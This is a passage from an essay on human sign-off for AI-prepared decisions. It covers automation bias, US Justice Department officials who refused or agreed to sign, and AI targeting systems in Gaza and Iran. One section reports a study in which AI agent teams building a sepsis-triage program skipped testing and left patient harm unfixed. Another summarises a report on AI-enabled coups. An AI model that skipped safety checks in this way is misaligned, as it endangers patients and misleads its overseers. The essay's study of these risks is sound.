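A reliable machine can have a similar effect. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to find defects in pictures of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had apparently inspected them. The robot marked the defects perfectly for three-quarters of the session, then missed five. Students checking after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. Yet both groups searched similar amounts of each picture for similar lengths of time, and both said they felt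 responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students working with the robot looked at the defects without paying full attention.

The case for a single approver assumes that people check more closely when they feel responsible. In this experiment, people felt responsible and carried out the checks, but still missed more defects than people working alone. At the experiment's rates, it would take two independent checkers after the robot to find the defects it had missed as reliably (88%) as one person working alone (85%). The experiment was small, though, and the students risked nothing by missing a defect on a circuit board.

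Adding people can even make a system less safe. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), warned that this could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three reasons:

- Common-mode error, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once
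- Social shirking, in which guards leave the work to one another
- Overcompensation, in which extra protection encourages people to take greater risks

All three problems could affect the benefits agency. The officials may rely on the same faulty income records, the lawyer may leave the checking to the caseworker, and the minister may propose riskier orders, believing that somebody will stop the bad ones. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of a simple security system supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Bunn replied to Sagan in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that such problems show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that more guards could still bring a substantial benefit. The mammogram experiments support Bunn's point, because pairs found more even when the second checker spent less time.

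### AI agents that share the preparation

The director's file may come from several AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports a form of diffusion of responsibility among such agents. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how far to put safety ahead of cost.

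Programs built by a team of one manager and eight coders caught fewer cases than programs built by a single agent. The difference was 59 percentage points with the most capable model, about 35 with the next two, and 5 or less with the two weakest. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it would harm patients, and less likely to attempt a fix if they discovered this. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average difference between single agents and teams. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that each agent can be acting sensibly by keeping to its assigned task, even though nobody then checks the whole program.

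The evidence is limited. In a second task, building a news recommender, the teams' shortfall was smaller and the same behaviours explained it less clearly. All the agents were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and another Claude model classified their behaviour.

In the benefits agency, one agent might match names to income records, another write the reasons and a third set up the payment changes, while none of them checks whether the finished list includes people who still qualify. The director might see that several agents had worked on the file and assume that one of them had done the caseworker's job. In the experiments, having agents review one another's work did not reliably solve the problem. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the safety of the whole system and give the team a written safety specification. This resembles the case for a single approver, but the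 agent in charge could change any part of the work, while the director may only be able to accept or reject it.

### Needing fewer people

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives a reason to keep more people involved that does not depend on how responsible any of them feel. Even dictators now rely on others, because military force requires personnel and government action requires civil servants. If AI can do that work, a small group, or even one person, could seize power with far less cooperation. The report is mainly about AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning. It argues that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of advanced AI projects are most likely to attempt such a coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

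The argument also applies to less dramatic orders. A minister who needs one signature can try one director after another. If each of five candidates independently had a 40% chance of refusing, at least one would sign about 99% of the time. If the order needs five signatures, the minister has to find a willing person for every post, and everyone who receives the order learns about it.

Involving more people also creates more potential leakers, and a minister cannot undo a leak by replacing the person responsible. Suppose an unlawful operation needs 100 people, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 63%. If AI reduces the number of people to one, that person would have to be about 63 times as likely to expose the operation to provide the same protection. A stronger sense of responsibility seems unlikely to have that large an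 effect.

This calculation assumes that the extra people understand what they are part of. A hundred clerks who each fill in one field of a form can't expose a plan they don't recognise. In routine benefits work, where mistakes are more common than conspiracy, one caseworker who can open the claimants' records may offer more protection than four more officials who see only the director's summary.

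## When officials have refused to sign

In the best-documented cases of officials refusing to sign, people, not machines, had prepared the papers. These cases can help explain why an official refuses, but they can't show whether AI preparation would change that. Most involve lawyers at the US Justice Department, who have duties to courts that a benefits director does not have. The people who signed matter as much as those who refused, because both groups would have refused if having to sign personally were enough to cause refusal.

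### The surveillance programme in 2004

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorised secret surveillance by the National Security Agency, some of it without warrants. He renewed the authorisation about every 45 days, and each time the attorney general, John Ashcroft, certified its "form and legality." Ashcroft relied on memos by John Yoo of the Office of Legal Counsel, which tells the executive branch what the law allows. WBUR (2009) reported that Ashcroft approved the programme for two and a half years before he learned exactly what the operations beyond wiretapping involved.

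Yoo left in May 2003, and two other lawyers, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, studied his memos. According to the Offices of Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), they were worried that Yoo had argued that a 1978 law restricting surveillance did not cover wartime operations, but had left out the section of that law that allows 15 days of surveillance without a warrant after Congress declares war. Philbin and Goldsmith later concluded that the memos did not accurately describe some of the activities, and so gave no basis for calling those activities legal. Even so, in late 2003 they advised Ashcroft to keep certifying the programme while they worked on a new analysis.

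In March 2004 Ashcroft fell seriously ill, and his deputy, James Comey, took over his powers. Comey would not support renewal unless the White House changed some of the activities, although Vice President Cheney warned him that he was risking thousands of lives. On March 10 the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and the chief of staff, Andrew Card, took the authorisation to Ashcroft's hospital room. Ashcroft told them his legal objections and said that Comey was now the attorney general. The next morning Bush signed the authorisation anyway, with Gonzales's certification in place of the Justice Department's.

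When the Justice Department refused to sign, the White House found a substitute for Attorney General Ashcroft's signature within a day. It also added a statement that Ashcroft had already approved the same activities by certifying the earlier authorisations. The refusal seems to have had less effect than the threat of resignations. According to Today in Civil Liberties History, Bush backed down after the FBI director and other senior officials threatened to resign.

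Ashcroft had certified the programme about 20 times before anyone refused, vouching for the same thing each time. The refusal came only after two lawyers had compared the memos with the programme and told him what was wrong.

### The case against New York's mayor

On February 10, 2025, Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, ordered Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney in Manhattan, to drop corruption charges against Mayor Eric Adams. His reasons were that he thought the prosecution looked politically motivated and kept Adams from governing and from helping to enforce immigration law. Sassoon would have had to present Bove's reasons to a judge, because the government needs a judge's permission to drop charges. The government could still have brought the charges again later.

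In her resignation letter, Sassoon (2025) told the attorney general that she could not make either argument in good faith. She considered the first a likely pretext and the second a trade of leniency for political help. She was confident that Adams was guilty, and nobody in the department had questioned the evidence. She cited her duty of candour to the court, asked for a meeting, and offered to resign if the attorney general would not reconsider.

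In *Letter from Acting Deputy Attorney General Emil Bove III*, Bove (2025) accepted her resignation, put two of her prosecutors on leave and moved the case to Washington, where other lawyers would file the motion. He argued that she had put her own judgment above that of an elected president and lacked information about the threats to public safety. He pointed out that a prosecutor from her own office had filed a motion to help carry out President Biden's release of the arms dealer Viktor Bout, a decision Bove called questionable. He also quoted a new policy allowing the department to discipline lawyers who decline to sign a brief because of their "personal political views or judgments."

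One of the two prosecutors, Hagan Scotten, also resigned. In *Resignation Letter from Assistant United States Attorney*, he corrected Bove by explaining that Sassoon had never asked him to file the motion, so he had never had the chance to refuse. He expected Bove to find someone who was "enough of a fool, or enough of a coward" to file it. By February 14, at least five career prosecutors besides Sassoon had resigned, according to Senate Judiciary Committee Democrats (2025).

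The department found someone to sign that day. Reuters reported that Bove had told the department's public integrity lawyers to find a signer among themselves, and that Edward Sullivan, a veteran prosecutor, volunteered to protect his colleagues. Bove signed too. If the report is right, Sullivan signed because he felt responsible towards his colleagues.

In *S.D.N.Y. U.S. Attorney Resigns Over The Eric Adams Case*, the legal commentator Lat argued that such refusals are useful even when someone else is available to sign, because President Trump would have to "own" the decision instead of attributing it to career prosecutors. Sullivan's signature weakened that effect, because he was a career prosecutor. In April 2025 the judge dismissed the charges but barred the government from reviving them, because the arrangement looked to him like a bargain. His reasoning supported Sassoon's main objection,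 though the ruling gave Adams more than Bove had asked for.

### A letter to a bank

A week after Bove's order, Denise Cheung, who headed the criminal division of the US attorney's office in Washington, refused to sign a letter to Citibank. The interim US attorney, Ed Martin, had asked her to freeze $20 billion in environmental grant money that the bank was holding, according to The New York Times' *EPA Cancels Climate Grants, Intensifying Battle Over $20 Billion* (2025).

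Cheung described the day in her resignation letter, which appears in The Washington Post's *Read the resignation letter by Denise Cheung, a veteran D.C. federal prosecutor* (2025). An FBI supervisor drafted a letter to the bank. A representative of the deputy attorney general suggested adding that the government had "probable cause" to seize the accounts. Cheung rejected that wording but agreed to email the FBI that there "may be" conduct worth investigating. The FBI then sent the bank a letter recommending a 30-day freeze.

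Martin thought a recommendation was too weak. He told Cheung to send a second letter, under both their names, ordering the bank not to release the money. She replied that the evidence did not support such an order and that she had no legal authority to give it, and he asked for her resignation.

Cheung was willing to sign a document that described a possibility but not one that gave an order, so her refusal depended on the document's exact wording. Her refusal did not free the money. The FBI had already sent its letter, and a month later House members (2025) complained that Citibank had been withholding the grants for weeks. Press reports said that Martin had also applied for a seizure warrant himself and that a magistrate judge had rejected it.

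### An appeal brief

On April 4, 2025, Erez Reuveni, a senior immigration lawyer at the Justice Department, told a judge that the government had deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador by mistake. An immigration official had already admitted this in a sworn statement. Reuveni gives his side of what followed in *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Erez Reuveni* (2025), which his lawyers submitted while challenging his dismissal.

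That evening his superiors circulated a draft appeal brief for him to sign. It argued that Abrego Garcia belonged to a terrorist organisation and had therefore lost his legal protection against removal to El Salvador. Reuveni objected that the record contained no evidence of membership, that membership would not by itself end the protection, and that the government could not raise the argument for the first time on appeal. The next draft had the same argument in a different section. At about 1:20 a.m. a superior told him that he had accepted the duty to sign when he took his new post. Reuveni replied, "I didn't sign up to lie." Somebody else signed, and the department filed the brief at 1:41 a.m. The department put Reuveni on leave within seven hours and fired him six days later.

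An earlier episode in the same document better shows the effect of a signature. On March 15 Reuveni heard that Bove would sign a notice defending the government's claim that it had not violated a court order on deportation flights. Reuveni still thought the claim was wrong, but he worried somewhat less once he believed that he and his staff would not have to defend it.

Two weeks later Reuveni held back another brief, which accepted that an injunction applied nationwide, because the Department of Homeland Security seemed to be treating the injunction as covering only three people. Two senior officials assured him by phone that they agreed with the brief, one of them saying "Yeah, buddy." Reuveni was already suspicious but could not check their assurance, so he had to rely on it, and he had his staff file the brief. He later learned that the department had never sent its officers any guidance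 on the injunction.

His account is disputed. Senate Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Summary of Documents Substantiating Erez Reuveni’s Whistleblower Disclosure* (2025) cites emails and texts to support it, and Senate Judiciary Committee Republicans' *Majority Response to Summary of Reuveni Documents* (2025) responds to that summary point by point.

### Bybee and the interrogation memos

Jay Bybee headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in August 2002, when he signed two memos on interrogating terrorism suspects. One interpreted the law against torture very narrowly. The other approved ten techniques, including waterboarding, for use on a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. John Yoo, a lawyer in the office, led the drafting. The department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates its lawyers, found that Bybee had not done the basic research or drafted any section.

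Bybee had read the memos, though, and commented on many drafts, at one point three in a day. He told investigators that he had reviewed them for logic and sometimes looked up the cases. The White House wanted both memos by the end of August 1, and Bybee signed after 10 p.m. Philbin, who would later object to the surveillance programme, had doubts about the passages on the president's wartime powers and on possible defences to a torture charge. He told Bybee he could sign anyway, because the conclusion did not depend on those passages.

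Michael Chertoff, then head of the criminal division, returned a draft the day he received it and assumed that the research was correct. He recalled saying that he did not necessarily disagree with the passage on presidential power but was "not in a position to sign onto this," though his signature was not required. Bybee's lawyers, Mahoney and Johnson, argued in *Classified Response to the U.S. Department of Justice Office of Professional Responsibility* that a dozen or more government lawyers had reviewed the memos and that none had told Bybee not to issue them. Responsibility can therefore spread among many people even when only one of them signs, since Bybee could take comfort from the reviewers while they could leave the final judgment to him.

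The lawyers were replying to the final report of July 2009, in which the investigators took a stricter view of Bybee's role. The investigators accepted that the head of the office did not have to check every citation, but thought his signature carried "a significant degree of personal responsibility" for following up problems that were visible or that colleagues had raised. They found that Yoo had committed intentional misconduct and that Bybee had recklessly disregarded his duty to give candid, independent advice.

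David Margolis, a senior department official, overturned both findings in *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct* (2010), deciding that the investigators had not identified a clear and known standard that the two men had broken. He concluded that the men had shown poor judgment, and the department did not refer them to the bar authorities. He counted Bybee's supervisory role and consultation with respected colleagues in Bybee's favour, so having others prepare and review the work helped to excuse the man who signed it.

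Bybee may still have felt responsible. The investigators lacked evidence that he knew the advice was one-sided, and if he agreed with it, he had no reason to refuse to sign. They noted that the drafts were dense and confident, and that Yoo's reputation gave them extra authority. An AI system's fluent writing and good record might have the same effect.

### The robo-signers

Mortgage company employees signed with far less scrutiny than Bybee. In many American states a lender must go to court to take a borrower's home, and usually supports its claim with a sworn statement from an employee who knows the account. After the housing crash, companies needed a great many of these statements. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed up to 10,000 documents a month. At that rate, working full time and doing nothing else, he would have had about a minute for each. In a Maine case he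 said he looked at the figures, did not read every paragraph and did not check that the exhibits were attached.

When testimony like his became widely known in 2010, several companies suspended foreclosures. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over this and other abuses.

The sworn foreclosure statements had most of what a certification should have, including a named signer, a specific claim to personal knowledge and a penalty for lying under oath. Yet employees kept signing them without checking. Many of the borrowers had fallen behind, so the employees may have assumed that mistakes were rare, as a director might with an AI system that is usually right. The comparison with officials is imperfect because the employees were company clerks with little authority to stop a foreclosure. But it shows that a personal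 signature can become routine even when signers swear they have done the checking.

### Experiments on signing

For several years, people seemed to be more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported this effect in 2012. In one laboratory experiment, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved for money. The researchers reported that 37% of those who signed first exaggerated, compared with 79% of those who signed last and 64% of those who did not sign. In a field experiment with 13,488 car insurance policies, customers who signed first supposedly reported driving about 10% more miles than those who signed last.

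In 2020 the same five researchers and two colleagues reported that they had found no benefit from signing first, either in five new experiments with 4,559 participants or in a close repeat of the original laboratory test with 1,235. The following year the research blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper. In 2023 the blog reported signs of tampering in the laboratory data as well. Ariely, who had handled the insurance data, and Gino, who had handled the laboratory data, both deny falsifying anything.

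The failed replication shows that moving the signature does not help, but it cannot show whether signing itself has an effect, because the researchers compared only people who signed. A much larger 2025 study by Janis Zickfeld and colleagues suggests that wording matters. They tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people who could cheat on taxes in a game played for money. Ten oaths raised honest payment by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the others had no clear effect.

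All of these participants were reporting on themselves and knew the truth. An approver vouches for someone else's work and may not know whether it is right, in which case an honesty oath would not help.

### Why these officials refused

The officials who refused mostly cited duty, which fits the idea that they felt personally responsible. But they wrote their letters to persuade, and people who resign have reason to present their motives well.

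Lawyers can also lose their licences for misleading a court. Sassoon cited New York's rule on candour and the disbarment of an Arizona prosecutor who had misused his office for political ends. Fear of professional discipline could explain why she and Reuveni refused, without any special sense of responsibility, and why Reuveni was relieved when he thought Bove would sign. But these lawyers faced a more immediate threat from their own department, which had announced that it might punish refusal. Bybee and Yoo had not even been referred to the bar, so a lawyer who cared only about penalties might well have signed.

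Concern for reputation is harder to rule out. The letters from Sassoon, Scotten and Cheung became public within days, and all three wrote partly about the standards of their profession. Far fewer people knew about the officials' objections in 2004, because the programme was secret, but resignations by the heads of the Justice Department and the FBI would soon have become public.

Good job prospects make it easier to refuse. Sassoon had clerked for a Supreme Court justice, a credential that law firms prize. But so had Yoo and Philbin, and Bybee already had a nomination to a federal appeals court when he signed the memos. Bybee's lawyers argued that he therefore had no reason to please the White House, though one could argue the opposite, since the Senate had not yet confirmed him. Good prospects might help an official act on an objection, but they don't give the official a reason to object.

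Political opposition does little to explain most of these refusals. Comey and Goldsmith were Bush appointees, and Scotten wrote that he did not share the generally negative view of the Trump administration.

The refusals best fit the view that the signature plays a modest role. Officials who already objected could no longer stay out of the matter once they were asked to sign. This would explain both Reuveni's relief in March and his refusal in April, whether he cared more about his conscience or his licence. Bybee had no serious objection, so having to sign did not lead him to refuse. Some officials act before they are asked to sign anything, as Scotten did when he resigned.

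### The cases nobody recorded

These cases became public because somebody resigned, sued, complained or started an investigation. An official who signs a doubtful paper and says nothing usually leaves only an ordinary signature, so nobody can calculate how often officials refuse. Ashcroft's roughly 20 certifications would look like routine paperwork if his department had not eventually objected. Stephan's signing habits became known because lawyers for homeowners questioned him under oath.

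Some refusals also never become public. A lawyer may say that she is too busy, or persuade a colleague to remove a false sentence before anyone asks her to sign. If the Deputy Attorney General's office had accepted Cheung's wording and Martin had been satisfied with the FBI's letter, Cheung's objection to "probable cause" would probably have stayed in an email. The public record therefore makes refusals look more dramatic than they are, and may make them look either more or less common.

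### What an approver of AI-prepared work might lack

The documented cases are too few for statistics, but comparing them suggests which conditions matter.

| Official | Knowledge of the matter | What the paper claimed | Time to consider it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashcroft, 2001–2003 | Did not know the exact nature of some activities | The programme was lawful | Unclear | Signed |
| Comey, 2004 | Had advice from two lawyers who had studied it for months | The programme was lawful | About six weeks | Refused |
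| Sassoon, 2025 | Led the office that had built the case | The reasons for dropping it were sound | Two days | Refused |
| Cheung, 2025 | Had reviewed the evidence herself | The government could order a freeze | One day | Refused |
| Reuveni, 2025 | Had argued the case in court | The record and the law supported the argument | One evening | Refused |
| Bybee, 2002 | Had edited drafts but left the research to others | The techniques were lawful | One to two weeks | Signed |
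| Stephan, around 2010 | Looked only at the figures | He knew the account personally | About a minute | Signed |

The officials who refused to sign mostly knew the facts before the paper reached them, or had advice from colleagues who did. Some had less time to read than officials who signed. Cheung and Reuveni refused within hours, while Bybee had at least several days before he signed. Reuveni could recognise the same argument in a new section because he had argued the case that day and had read the earlier draft. When software prepares the whole file, the approver may see only the final version and never do the work that gives officials this knowledge.

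Time matters more when the approver starts with no knowledge. Cheung could settle her question in a day because it was narrow and she had prosecuted crimes for more than 20 years. The benefits director would need to open thousands of files to be similarly confident about 4,000 names.

The approver may also have nothing specific to object to. Cheung could accept "may be" and reject "probable cause" because each was a definite claim about the evidence. A button marked "approve" contains no such claim, so a director can press it without deciding whether the records support the list. Precise wording would help only a director who could check it, since Stephan's statements were precise too.

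The officials who refused also had people to consult. Comey had Goldsmith and Philbin, Cheung spoke to experienced prosecutors in her office, and Sassoon's team read her letter to the attorney general before the department accepted her resignation. Consultation does not always lead to refusal, since Bybee talked to Philbin and still signed. But a director alone with a finished file would have to find, test and act on any objection without anyone else who knew the case.

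## Approving AI-prepared target lists

Some military officers already work as the director does, approving people and places that software has proposed as targets. The best-known cases are Israel's Lavender system in Gaza and the American Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran. Most of what the public knows about both comes from anonymous sources who spoke to journalists. These sources can report how long an officer had for each target or what warnings appeared on a screen, but their accounts are much weaker evidence of how responsible another person felt.

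### From data to strike

The Washington Post described the Israeli process in December 2024, after interviewing more than a dozen people and obtaining documents. A target passes through roughly these steps:

1. Intercepted messages, phone data, drone footage and satellite images go into a shared database called "the pool".
2. Algorithms search the pool. Lavender scores how likely each person is to belong to a militant group, and a system called the Gospel finds tunnels, rocket launchers and other sites.
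3. An intelligence analyst vets the recommendation.
4. A senior officer and a military lawyer check that the target is lawful before it enters the "target bank".
5. Software estimates how many civilians an attack would put at risk.
6. A commander decides whether to strike.

Several people can stop a strike, but they don't all see the same information. Analysts could look up the data behind a prediction, but the reports senior commanders received did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official told the Post. A commander who doesn't know that software chose a target can't be deferring to it because it is a machine, but also can't allow for its known weaknesses. An internal audit found, for example, that some systems misunderstood Arabic slang.

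The American process also starts from databases, which the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees. Maven combines intelligence from many sources in one program, where staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. Commanders then approve the strikes.

An essay from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) distinguishes between how such systems may change people's responses to a recommendation and how they may increase the number of targets and the speed of attacks. The second effect could kill more people by mistake even if approvers are as careful as before. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and that an AI system produced 100 a day. If approvers wrongly approved 1% of targets in both periods, mistakes would rise from one every two years to one a day.

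### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine published Yuval Abraham's report on the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to identify targets in Gaza. According to the report, the army relied almost completely on a system called Lavender in the first weeks of the war, when the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists and did not have to examine the intelligence behind a name, the report said. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

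That check would catch few mistakes. According to the Post, people could get a higher score for being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or for often changing their phone or address. Civilians in a war zone may do either, and half of them are male.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) replied that it strikes only military targets and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions, and described Lavender as "simply a database". Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the two accounts agree that a machine processes the data first, and differ on how much analysis people do afterwards. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

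### Seconds, hours and cut-offs

Kahn and colleagues, citing the Post's investigation, think reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They argue that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

The Post's article supports their point about commanders better than their point about time. It reports that vetting took from three minutes to five hours, which suggests that 20 seconds was not typical. But it also reports that the army relaxed its checks at the start of the war. Analysts had needed two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but now they needed only one. In some cases, poorly trained soldiers attacked people without confirming the prediction, and at times the only requirement was that the target was male. One source thought it acceptable to halve the work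 in wartime, but added that "they sometimes cut all the work." The 20-second account may therefore be accurate for some units or weeks.

If commanders' choices mattered most, they settled much of the outcome before analysts reviewed any names. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict cut-off produces 1,000 names, of which 5% are wrong. A looser cut-off adds 2,000 names, of which 20% are wrong, raising the number of mistakes from 50 to 450. Analysts would have to catch 89% of the mistakes on the longer list to leave as few as the shorter list has with no checking.

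Commanders also decided how many civilian deaths to accept. A former IDF legal adviser told the Post that in 2014 the limit was one civilian for a high-level militant. The Israeli group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimonies, said the limit in the Gaza war was about 15 civilians for a low-level Hamas member. The IDF says its assessments comply with the law of armed conflict. If the testimonies are right, better checking would not have prevented the deaths commanders accepted, because an analyst could spend five hours confirming a target's identity and still send forward a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

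Two officers described their own experience. One, quoted in The Guardian's *The Machine Did It Coldly*, said that everyone there had lost people in the Hamas attacks of October 7, and that the machine "did it coldly", which "made it easier." The other said they had added nothing to the process except "a stamp of approval." These remarks fit Cummings's idea of a moral buffer, but something can become emotionally easier without feeling less like one's own responsibility. The second officer was also describing a contribution to the work, which is different from answering for a death, and felt uneasy enough about the role to question it to a journalist.

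Another soldier objected to how his unit estimated civilian casualties. The unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza by comparing the number of mobile phones in a district with its usual population. If the result suggested that a building was at most 25% occupied, the software showed a green light, and the case could go to a commander. The soldier was stunned by how crude this was, since children may have no phone and batteries run out. The Post does not report that he refused to do the assessments.

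*Black Box Warfare*, a study whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, tested 2,015 Israeli personnel on a close replica of a real targeting system. They tended to distrust advice because it came from a machine, a tendency known as algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced this aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

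No lives depended on the participants' decisions, and an experiment is unlikely to reproduce the workload of the first weeks of a war. But the West Point cadets also followed wrong AI advice less often than the public did. If soldiers tend to be sceptical when they have time to think, any rubber-stamping in Gaza may have resulted more from workload and permission to skip checks than from trust in the software.

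The IDF told the Post that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. That gives an inquiry someone to question. But if +972's sources are right, the officer had neither the evidence nor the time that Crootof and colleagues require before someone can fairly be blamed. The commanders who set the cut-off and relaxed the checks had more control over the number of mistakes.

### Maven and the school in Minab

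The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and US forces hit over 1,000 targets on the first day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon used Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using Maven had earlier matched, with 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war.

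At about 10:45 that morning, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead differ. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilians killed, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 people. UN and Iranian officials put the toll at at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12, according to Air Force Times. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Bloomberg later counted at least 123 children among the dead.

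The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. Just Security reported that experts identified fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States is known to have used in the war, and that a video showed one striking the naval base next door. A preliminary military inquiry also found that US forces were likely responsible. ProPublica reported that President Trump first said, without evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran". By July the administration had not directly accepted blame, according to the Associated Press (2026).

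Satellite images show how the mistake could have happened. In 2013 the school building was part of the naval compound. By 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance. The school also had a website. Just Security reports that the preliminary inquiry attributed the strike to outdated target coding from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

Other details depend on anonymous sources or on documents that the Pentagon has not released:

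- CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts were part of the Pentagon's own target-development platform. A separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but the findings never reached the database.
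- An analyst had written a note identifying the site as a school, and the people preparing the strikes missed it, according to The Decoder.
- Bloomberg reported in September that Maven had recommended the site. As Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises it, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed old intelligence and satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline overstates this by naming only AI.

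Earlier reports gave AI a smaller part in the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said people were at fault. The accounts may be compatible, because a system that reads an old record listing a site as a naval base will probably recommend attacking that site.

### Overriding a warning

Automation bias explains only part of what these reports describe. In CNN's account, commanders went ahead after the software flagged the problem, so they may have accepted a machine's recommendation of a target while ignoring a machine's warning about it.

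People at different levels also had different chances to notice the mistake. Semafor points out that reviewers who had only the old information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. To notice the mistake, they would have needed to compare recent satellite images with earlier ones. The commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings did not know one target was a school, but they knew some of the information was unreliable, so, like a director in that position, they could have held the list back for checking.

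Automation may have left fewer people to recheck targets. Suppose 300 of 1,000 targets carried a warning and each of those needed two hours of work by one analyst. A cell of 2,000 analysts could finish in two hours, while a cell of 20 would need 30 hours. Analysts had not updated all the information before the strikes began. But the United States and Israel chose when to start the war, so they at least partly set the deadline themselves.

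None of this shows how responsible the commanders felt. A person may hurry because the outcome feels remote, or because they feel a strong duty to the troops who need targets. Bandura distinguishes duty to superiors from accountability for effects, so a commander could have felt very responsible and still not stopped. American policy already required human judgment over the use of force, and according to CNN, people exercised it when they decided that speed mattered more than the warnings.

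### The Minab inquiries

The Pentagon appointed a general from outside Central Command, which ran the war, to investigate. Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that Central Command received the general's findings in April and then held on to them. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress had demanded their release. In September, Bloomberg's sources still described the review as unreleased.

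Cohen also reports that the military had not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence. A source said that leaders were in "damage control". A year earlier, the Defense Intelligence Agency had embarrassed the White House by assessing that US strikes had not destroyed Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. A US official said instead that the independent investigation replaced the third stage. If the source is right, intelligence officers had a recent example of how an unwelcome finding could hurt their careers.

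The official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. This is an example of the problem of many hands, because the people who might share responsibility include whoever left the database out of date, whoever missed the note, the officials who cut staff and the commanders who approved the strikes. President Trump told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." Thompson would expect a careful inquiry to get further, for example by establishing who saw the alerts and who had the authority to hold back a target.

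Outside bodies have been more willing to assign fault, mostly to institutions. Human Rights Watch (2026) said the preliminary findings showed a violation of the laws of war and not "a blameless mistake". The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that the failure to take precautions was so obvious that those who chose the target could hardly deny that they consciously accepted the risk. According to *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026), a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the strike may have been a war crime. The mission also found that Iran may have committed crimes.

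Crootof (2026) states her argument in her title, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. She recalls two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and another in 2021 that killed 10 civilians. The government called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake", so officials were using language that avoids assigning fault well before the Iran war. Blaming Maven alone for Minab would go further and come close to agency laundering, because people decided to use old records and to go ahead despite the warnings. Blaming only the last person to approve the target would risk creating a moral crumple zone.

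### Whether these systems reduce harm

Supporters of AI targeting argue that it makes attacks more accurate. The IDF told the Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" because combining more information makes the process more precise. Blaise Misztal, of a Washington institute that supports Israel's use of the technology, expects faster targeting to shorten wars and so reduce casualties. People also make fatal mistakes. Kahn and colleagues write that the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but that the crew rejected its answer. Tal Mimran, the former IDF legal adviser, thinks Western armies must adopt AI, but he doubts that it has improved decisions as much as it has sped them up.

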